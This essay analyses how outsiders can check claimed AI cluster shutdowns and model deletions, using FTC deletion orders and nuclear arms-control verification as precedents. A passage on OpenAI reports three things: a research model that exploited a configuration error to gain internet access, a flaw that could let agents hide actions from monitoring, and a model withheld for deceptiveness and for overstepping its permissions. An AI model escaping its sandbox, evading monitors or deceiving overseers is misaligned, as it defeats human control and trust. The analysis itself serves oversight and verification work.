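- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, numerical descriptions of the faces of users who had not agreed to their creation;
- within 90 days, any model or algorithm that it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

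Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records within ten days, interview anyone connected with the company who agreed, and send its staff to pose as customers or suppliers. The order did not require an independent expert to search the company's servers.

The company could also keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, including evidence for a lawsuit. It had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then delete it within 30 days after the requirement ended. A company can therefore lawfully keep a model for some time after being ordered to delete it.

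The public could read the order, but the sworn statements went to the FTC. Outsiders could learn what Everalbum had to delete and that lying about it would be a crime, but not how many models the company had deleted or how it had searched for copies. The FTC also depended on the company's records to identify the models. Examining a model's weights can't establish which data produced them, as Thudi and colleagues showed for unlearning.

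The threat of prosecution makes a deliberate lie less likely, but perjury requires the signatory to know the statement is false. Suppose half of all companies with a surviving copy do not know about it and would sign in good faith. Even if the threat deterred all the others, a signed statement would be only twice as likely from a company with no copy as from one with a copy.

Later orders applied the same remedy to other kinds of data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built with data from Kurbo, its health app for children as young as eight. Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms Made with Data* (2022) reports that the company had allegedly collected the children's information without parental consent. By July 2023 CyberScoop had counted five cases, including one in which Amazon's camera company Ring had to delete algorithms derived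 from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

The FTC's proposed order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required it to delete photos and videos from its facial-recognition system, plus any data, models or algorithms derived from them, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Rite Aid also had to direct third parties to delete what they had received. This addresses copies outside Rite Aid's control, but the FTC must then rely on more companies' statements that they have deleted the material.

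In the most recent case, the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos in 2014 to Clarifai, which develops facial recognition. The FTC's March 2026 settlement with OkCupid only barred the site and its owner from misrepresenting their privacy policies, and the FTC did not order Clarifai to delete anything. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data.

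The public learned this because Reuters saw the certification and Trahan's office described the company's answer. Clarifai did not respond when asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Without a list of model names or versions, outsiders cannot do even a declared-item check, because they don't know which models to check for.

Such orders may become rarer. Wilf-Townsend argues that they can be grossly disproportionate, because a company might have to destroy a very valuable model over a tiny fraction of the data used to train it. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy and no statute specifically provided for it. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deleting data and algorithms is viewed as one of "the more extreme measures".

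Existing orders may not last either. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. An observer who relies on an order should check that it is still in force.

Private settlements can require a company to delete data but not models, so a report that a company must "delete the data" is not evidence that it must delete a model. In its $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but not the models it had trained.

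### OpenAI's pause and the model it shelved

No regulator ordered the best-known AI pauses of 2026, so outsiders had even less evidence to rely on. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports OpenAI's 23 October statement that training had resumed on 1 October, with tighter security and no internet access. If this was the first public notice, anyone relying on the earlier announcement would have wrongly believed for 22 days that training was still paused.

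NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) reports that the pause also covered internal use of the models, which customers cannot test. The date of the incident is also unclear, since NDTV puts it on 2 September and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives 20 September.

Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Their findings, published on 22 October, included a flaw that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the organisations it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The Straits Times article about the pause names both organisations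 but does not report that either confirmed when training stopped or restarted.

OpenAI had also planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It confirmed that it had dropped the plan after the Wall Street Journal first reported this, according to Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë*. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, publicly attributed the decision to the model falling short of the company's standard for staying within its permissions and to problems with how it reported its actions to users.

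S2PMag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) cites The Wall Street Journal as reporting that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests. These results must have come from people with access to the tests, and readers cannot check them. Origo also describes simulated tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, but these involved the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so they do not confirm what OpenAI found in GPT-6.1.

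The statement that OpenAI had cancelled the release is credible, because giving up a launch costs money and any customer would notice if the model appeared in ChatGPT.

News reports described the decision very differently. Hale (2026) used the headline *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, but wrote in the summary that the model was likely to face delays. S2PMag wrote that OpenAI had abandoned the model. Origo reports that OpenAI may use the model's base for further training, which could produce later models, so abandoning the model may not mean that it no longer exists.

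If so, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra satisfies none of the five claims in the first section. OpenAI withheld one version from the public and left itself free to develop the weights further. It has since resumed training its most advanced models, but its account, as reported by The Straits Times, does not identify them. If a later model is built from the same base, outsiders will probably learn of the connection only if OpenAI or an insider discloses it.

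### Accounts, write-offs and court papers

A company whose shares trade in the United States takes a bigger risk by lying in its accounts than in a press release. Its chief executive and finance chief must certify its periodic reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Investors can also sue over misleading statements. Private companies usually do not have to file such reports.

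A company's accounts can give some evidence of what it intends. American accounting rules do not let a company treat equipment that is only temporarily idle as abandoned. If the company in the opening example records a charge for abandoned chips, and its auditor accepts the charge, it has in effect stated in its accounts that the chips are not just temporarily idle. An ordinary write-down is much weaker evidence, because it may mean only that the company expects to earn less from chips that are still running.

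Many closures would leave no visible trace in a company's accounts. Suppose the company bought its chips for $300 million and spreads the cost evenly over six years. If it shredded them after four years, it would write off the remaining $100 million, which a large company could combine with other charges. After six years their book value would be zero, so shredding them would produce no charge, even though they may still work. Deleting a model usually leaves no trace either, because companies generally record research and training costs as expenses when they incur them, not as an asset they could later write off.

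*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats financial audits as a supplement to its main methods. An auditor can check whether a company's cash flows are consistent. Continued payments for electricity or rented chips might contradict a claimed shutdown, though outsiders seldom see individual payments. The company could forge documents, but this is harder if employees can report it.

Court papers can be much more specific. In the OkCupid case, they include an email in which Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, told an OkCupid co-founder that the dating site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". The email helps explain how Clarifai came to seek the photos in 2014, but it can't show whether a model trained on them still existed in 2026.

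In a lawsuit about a model that a company says it deleted, the opposing side could demand backup logs and question engineers under oath. That might reveal a copy the company had failed to mention, or show that it had searched carelessly for copies. Outsiders would see only what was in the public court file, and judges often seal technical evidence to protect trade secrets.

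## Making a shutdown visible without admitting inspectors

An owner that has closed a cluster may want outsiders to believe it without letting them into the building. It can take cooperative measures, which are steps that make the shutdown visible from outside. The best-documented examples come from the United States and the Soviet Union, which began limiting their nuclear missiles in the 1970s without admitting each other's inspectors.

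### Missile silos left open to the sky

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into how to check such agreements without access to the other side's territory. Both agreements relied on national technical means, in practice mainly satellites.

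Satellites can check a promise only if the other side doesn't interfere with them or hide what is being checked. In the agreement on offensive missiles, reprinted in *1972 SALT I* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Neither had to change its existing construction practices to comply.

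The agreement let the Soviet Union put more missiles on submarines if it dismantled older launchers. In July 1974 a joint commission settled what dismantling meant. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976) quotes its four conditions:

- nobody could use the launcher to fire a missile;
- national technical means could detect any attempt to reactivate it;
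- reactivating it would not take substantially less time than building a new one;
- the work would proceed without unreasonable delay.

To decommission a silo, crews had to remove the missile from the site but did not have to destroy it. They had to dismantle or destroy the silo's door, its rails, the exhaust ducts, the launch tube and the structure at the top, then take the pieces away. The hole had to stay open for six months before they could fill it with earth.

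These rules gave analysts something definite to look for. The Soviet Union should have dismantled 51 launchers by about 1 March 1976, but the CIA found that it had finished only eight. A State Department report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) puts the number overdue at 41, which implies that ten had been fully dismantled. The Soviet Union admitted the delay before the United States could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to hold back new submarines until then.

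On 1 June the Soviet Union declared all 51 launchers dismantled, and by late September it claimed 61. In October the CIA could confirm only about 39 as fully dismantled under the rules. Crews had essentially finished work on another 20 but had left some equipment behind. The CIA had therefore detected from outside that the Soviet Union was overstating its progress, even where only leftover equipment remained. The State Department treated such lapses as minor because the launchers could not fire missiles or be quickly restored.

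Covers over missile silos caused more trouble than the dismantling did. In 1977 American analysts saw a large net over a Soviet test silo and objected. The Soviet Union denied that the agreement applied, but later removed the net. It complained in turn about the shelters of about 250 square metres that American crews put over silos during construction work. The United States said the shelters were only for bad weather, cut their size by almost half, and stopped using them in May 1979. An AI company would invite the same suspicion if it put a tent over its cooling yard, even if the tent was only there to keep the rain off.

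The Soviet Union also asked about 177 launchers for two obsolete American missiles, Atlas and Titan I. The United States had deactivated them by the end of 1966, years before the two sides agreed on any procedure, and had to explain afterwards why it could not easily bring them back. An AI owner could avoid the same difficulty by agreeing with its critics, before decommissioning starts, on what they need to see.

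### What START left to satellites and what it gave to inspectors

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, combined satellites with inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* reproduces the rules for destroying each kind of weapon.

| Item | What the owner had to do | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | Remove or destroy the door, dig out the silo to 8 metres or blast it to 6, and leave the hole open for 90 days | Satellites |
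| Submarine launch tubes | Cut out the missile section, or the tubes and the hull around them, with the submarine in view | Satellites |
| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail, separate the wings, cut the fuselage in two and leave the remains in view for 90 days | Satellites, with a right to inspect |
| Mobile missile | Burn or blow up any fuel left in it, then crush, cut or blow up the stages | Inspectors, who watched |
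| Mobile launcher | Cut up the launching frame and part of the vehicle | Inspectors, who watched |

The crew had to sever a bomber's tail at a point "obviously not an assembly joint", so that nobody could bolt it back on. The owner could remove the remains before the 90 days were up if inspectors had come and confirmed the destruction.

START relied on satellites to verify the destruction of silos because silos are large and fixed. For mobile missiles, it required inspectors to confirm the type and number, read a unique identifier on each missile, and watch the destruction. A data centre's cooling plant is also large and fixed, but its chips can be moved, as mobile missiles can. START therefore offers little support for the idea that outsiders could confirm the destruction of chips from satellite images, however cooperative the owner.

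START also let each side choose what it would see. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty*, one country could name an air base and ask the other to move the bombers there into the open. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. The short notice gave the owner less time to prepare a misleading scene. Each side could make seven requests a year, covering bombers and mobile launchers.

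### Two demolitions in North Korea

On 27 June 2008 North Korea blew up the cooling tower of its reactor at Yongbyon, which had produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. It had invited about 16 foreign journalists, according to The Korea Times (2008). 6abc's *North Korea destroys reactor tower* reports that Sung Kim, the US State Department's leading expert on the Koreas, also attended.

The explosion was real, but it removed very little. North Korea had shut the reactor down in July 2007, and Daily NK reports that crews stripped the tower of its cooling equipment months before the explosion, in front of American witnesses. Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, photographed the empty interior in February 2008. In a trip report quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Extraordinary Access in Yongbyon to Witness Disablement*, he concluded that North Korea had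 decided to end plutonium production if the other countries kept their side of the deal, but had "retained a hedge" in case they didn't. North Korea later housed uranium centrifuges in one of the disabled buildings he had visited.

Experts disagreed about how long it would take to replace the tower. The Foreign Policy Association's *North Korean Progress* quotes a CNN report in which experts estimated a year or longer, while 6abc called the tower simple and easy to rebuild. When North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, 38 North's *Satellite Images Show New Construction at North Korea’s Plutonium Production Reactor* (2013) pointed out that it did not need a new tower. It could pipe in river water from a pump house built for a new reactor next door, which might take weeks, compared with six months for a new tower. Images showed steam on 31 August and, according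 to 38 North's *More Evidence That North Korea Has Restarted Its 5 MWe Reactor* (2013), hot water pouring into the river on 19 September. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea intel confirms North Korean nuclear reactor restart* (2013) reported that South Korea's intelligence chief confirmed the restart in October.

Demolishing the tower had also deprived outsiders of a good indicator, because steam from it used to show that the reactor was running. Images from November and December 2013 showed no steam, so the Institute for Science and International Security's *Increased Activity at the Yongbyon Nuclear Site* relies on the water discharge to infer that the reactor was probably operating.

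The second demolition took place on 24 May 2018, when North Korea set off explosives at three tunnels in Punggye-ri, its nuclear test site. It invited foreign journalists to watch, but no independent nuclear experts. The journalists could film the blasts and the collapsed entrances, but not the condition of the tunnels deeper in the mountain. In 2022 satellite images showed new digging at one of the tunnels, and that June the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported signs that it was open again.

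North Korea destroyed what it said it would destroy, but both demolitions would have failed the SALT condition on reactivation time. It could still restore each facility's function much faster than by building a new reactor or test site.

### Steps an AI owner could take

An owner can adapt these measures to a data centre. The costs below are for a 100 MW cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Measure | What it can prove | What an owner could stage | Main cost |
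|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantling cooling and power equipment in view | The site cannot run a large cluster until somebody rebuilds it | An upgrade presented as a closure, or the removal of equipment the site no longer needed | The equipment, and other uses of the building |
| Publishing serial numbers before destruction | The owner has committed itself to a claim about particular chips | A list that leaves some chips out | Competitors learn what the company owned |
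| Releasing utility data | The metered load fell, and when | A change of power source | The figures reveal how the owner ran the site |
| Broadcasting the destruction | Somebody destroyed objects that looked like the chips | The destruction of other or already broken hardware | The chips, worth up to $3 billion at $30,000 each |
| Hiring an independent witness | A named person with a reputation to lose saw the work | A tour of only what the owner wants seen | Fees, and the risk to trade secrets |

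Dismantling equipment is most convincing when the missing parts are slow to replace. Manufacturers build large transformers to order and can take years to deliver them, so removing transformers delays a restart more than removing fans does. The owner should also say what else could cool or power the hall. On a campus with several data centres, pipes from the next building could replace the dismantled cooling equipment, as a pump house replaced the demolished cooling tower at Yongbyon.

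The empty concrete should stay uncovered long enough for a satellite to photograph it clearly. If a satellite passes once a week and clouds spoil half of its images, a one-week display has a 50% chance of yielding no usable image. Over 12 weeks, a little less than START's 90 days, the chance falls to 1 in 2<sup>12</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000.

If the owner publishes serial numbers first, outsiders can help choose which chips to examine. The owner could announce that it will use the next national lottery draw, which it cannot predict, to select 44 chips from its list, the same number as the auditor sampled in the earlier example. Just before being shredded on camera, each selected chip could use its built-in key to sign a number also drawn that day. The signature would show that a chip with that key was still working, but viewers would have to rely on the camera to know that it was the chip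 being shredded.

A company that wants to keep its inventory private could publish only a fingerprint of the list, like those used in proofs of retrievability, then reveal the selected entries. But outsiders would lose the main benefit of a public list, which is being able to look up a chip that later appears for sale.

The same idea has a limited use for models. Before deleting a model, the company could publish a fingerprint of its weights. If an exact copy appeared later, anyone could confirm that it was the model the company had claimed to delete. The fingerprint costs almost nothing to produce and reveals nothing useful about the weights, but even a slightly modified copy of the model would not match it.

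Utility data are better evidence if they come straight from the utility, start at least a year before the closure and continue after it. Continued publication would have helped at Yongbyon, where outsiders lost one indicator and had to find another.

An owner's refusal to release such data is weak evidence of deceit if honest owners refuse too. If owners of closed sites were as reluctant as the Texas developers, who agreed to publish figures for only six of more than 400 projects, about 98.5% of honest owners would refuse. Even if every dishonest owner refused, the likelihood ratio for honesty would be 0.985, so a refusal would barely lower confidence that a site had closed.

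### When a witness becomes an inspector

A journalist invited to film what the owner chooses to show has no inspection rights and is still an outside observer, though with a better view. A witness whose contract allows them to choose the room, open a rack, read the backup logs or return unannounced does have inspection rights, even if the company calls the visit a tour, so what they learn is no longer outside observation.

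People who read the witness's report still can't check the shutdown themselves, so they have to rely on the witness's word. How much they can trust it depends on who chose what to examine, whether the witness knew beforehand how many chips there were, and whether the owner could veto the report. Payment also matters, because a witness who depends on the owner for future work has a reason to please the owner. The report also covers only what the witness checked. For example, METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI did not include the later fixes.

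Yongbyon shows the difference access can make. Journalists at the demolition saw a tower fall, but Hecker's group, which had gone inside with its own cameras four months earlier, could report that the disablement was genuine and that North Korea had kept the ability to reverse it.

### A worked example

A company says it has closed a 100 MW cluster, destroyed its 100,000 chips and deleted the model it trained on them. An observer starts with even odds on each of three claims:

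- *Site*: the cluster no longer runs at the named address.
- *Chips*: the owner has destroyed every chip. The alternative is that it kept a tenth of them in working order somewhere else.
- *Model*: no copy is left. The alternative is that one copy is in storage.

The likelihood ratios below are illustrative. They assume that every piece of evidence comes out in the company's favour.

| Evidence | Site | Chips | Model |
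|---|---|---|---|
| Images show a cold, quiet site | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No insider speaks out, and searches find no other site | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| **Unaided observer, combined** | **6** | **2** | **1.05** |
| Cooling and power equipment dismantled in view | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility data show almost no load | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Serial numbers published and a random sample shredded on camera | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Witness confirms the company's account | 2 | 5 | 1.2 |
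| **New measures, combined** | **200** | **50** | **1.2** |

Multiplying the ratios gives the unaided observer odds of 6:1, or 86%, that the site has been decommissioned. The new measures raise those odds to 1,200:1. They raise the odds for the chips from 2:1 to 100:1, but for the model only from 1.05:1 to 1.26:1, or about 56%, because an owner with a copy on another drive could pass almost every check.

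Multiplication is valid only if the measures fail independently, and here they may not. If the company left 10,000 chips off its list, the lottery could not select them, the camera would not show them and the witness might never hear of them. Let *L* be the combined ratio of the new measures if they were independent, and *q* the chance that one deception would defeat all of them together. If an honest company would always pass, then:

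*combined ratio = 1 ÷ (q + (1 − q) ÷ L)*

With *L* at 50 and *q* at 20%, the combined ratio for the chips is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 50), or about 4.6 instead of 50. More cameras would raise *L*, but the combined ratio could never exceed 1 ÷ *q*, which is 5.

The next table applies the same 20% to all three claims, and adds a sceptical observer who starts at 10%.

| Starting point and evidence | Site | Chips | Model |
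|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 50%, unaided | 86% | 67% | 51% |
| Starts at 50%, new measures independent | 99.9% | 99% | 56% |
| Starts at 50%, *q* = 20% | 97% | 90% | 55% |
| Starts at 10%, unaided | 40% | 18% | 10% |
| Starts at 10%, new measures independent | 99% | 92% | 12% |
| Starts at 10%, *q* = 20% | 77% | 51% | 12% |

The result depends much less on the strength of each measure than on the shared weakness. If every new ratio for the site and the chips were halved but the measures stayed independent, an observer who started at 50% would still be 99% confident about the site and 96% confident about the chips. The shared weakness especially affects a sceptic, whose confidence about the chips falls from 92% to 51%.

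A *q* of 20% is probably too pessimistic for the site, because the owner does not control the satellites and the utility's meter would have to be wrong in the same way as the images. It may be too optimistic for the chips, since every measure starts from the owner's list. The manufacturer's records would help more than another broadcast because they could show how many chips should be on that list.

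### What inspectors would add

In the worked example, inspectors would help mainly by reducing *q*. They could count the chips before destruction, compare the count with sales records and look in rooms the owner had not offered to show. If this cut *q* for the chips from 20% to 1%, the sceptic's confidence that the owner had destroyed them all would rise from 51% to 88%.

As well as counts, START gave each side the right to return to sites the other had declared closed, to confirm that nobody was using them for forbidden work, and to inspect suspect sites for covert assembly of mobile missiles. An outside observer has no equivalent of either right.

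*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025 draft) would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, at least initially. Its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, limits how many chips anyone may keep together outside monitored facilities. As worded, the limit would also cover chips that are switched off, because it doesn't depend on how the chips are used. If a company closed the 100 MW cluster by cutting the power, its 100,000 chips would still have to be monitored. Inspectors could count those chips even in storage, where an outsider could hardly detect them.

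For chips outside declared sites, the draft combines supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand to see a suspected site. It concludes that the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but says that better AI methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

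*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues that had not been formally peer-reviewed, is more cautious about the technology. Besides its three approaches based on people, it proposes three technical ones: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power use. It finds that states could eventually make each of the six strong enough to verify compliance on its own. But until research and engineering make substantial progress, a determined violator could probably get around the technical ones. The approaches based on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be.

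The paper also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it does not cover a copy of a model on a drive. Inspectors would add little to the last column of the worked example. Even with access to every declared building, they would still face the burden of proving a negative that Harack and colleagues describe in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

A refusal would mean more under an agreement with inspection rights. A company that turns away a journalist may only be protecting its trade secrets. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that inspectors could presume the refusal was hiding a more serious violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.
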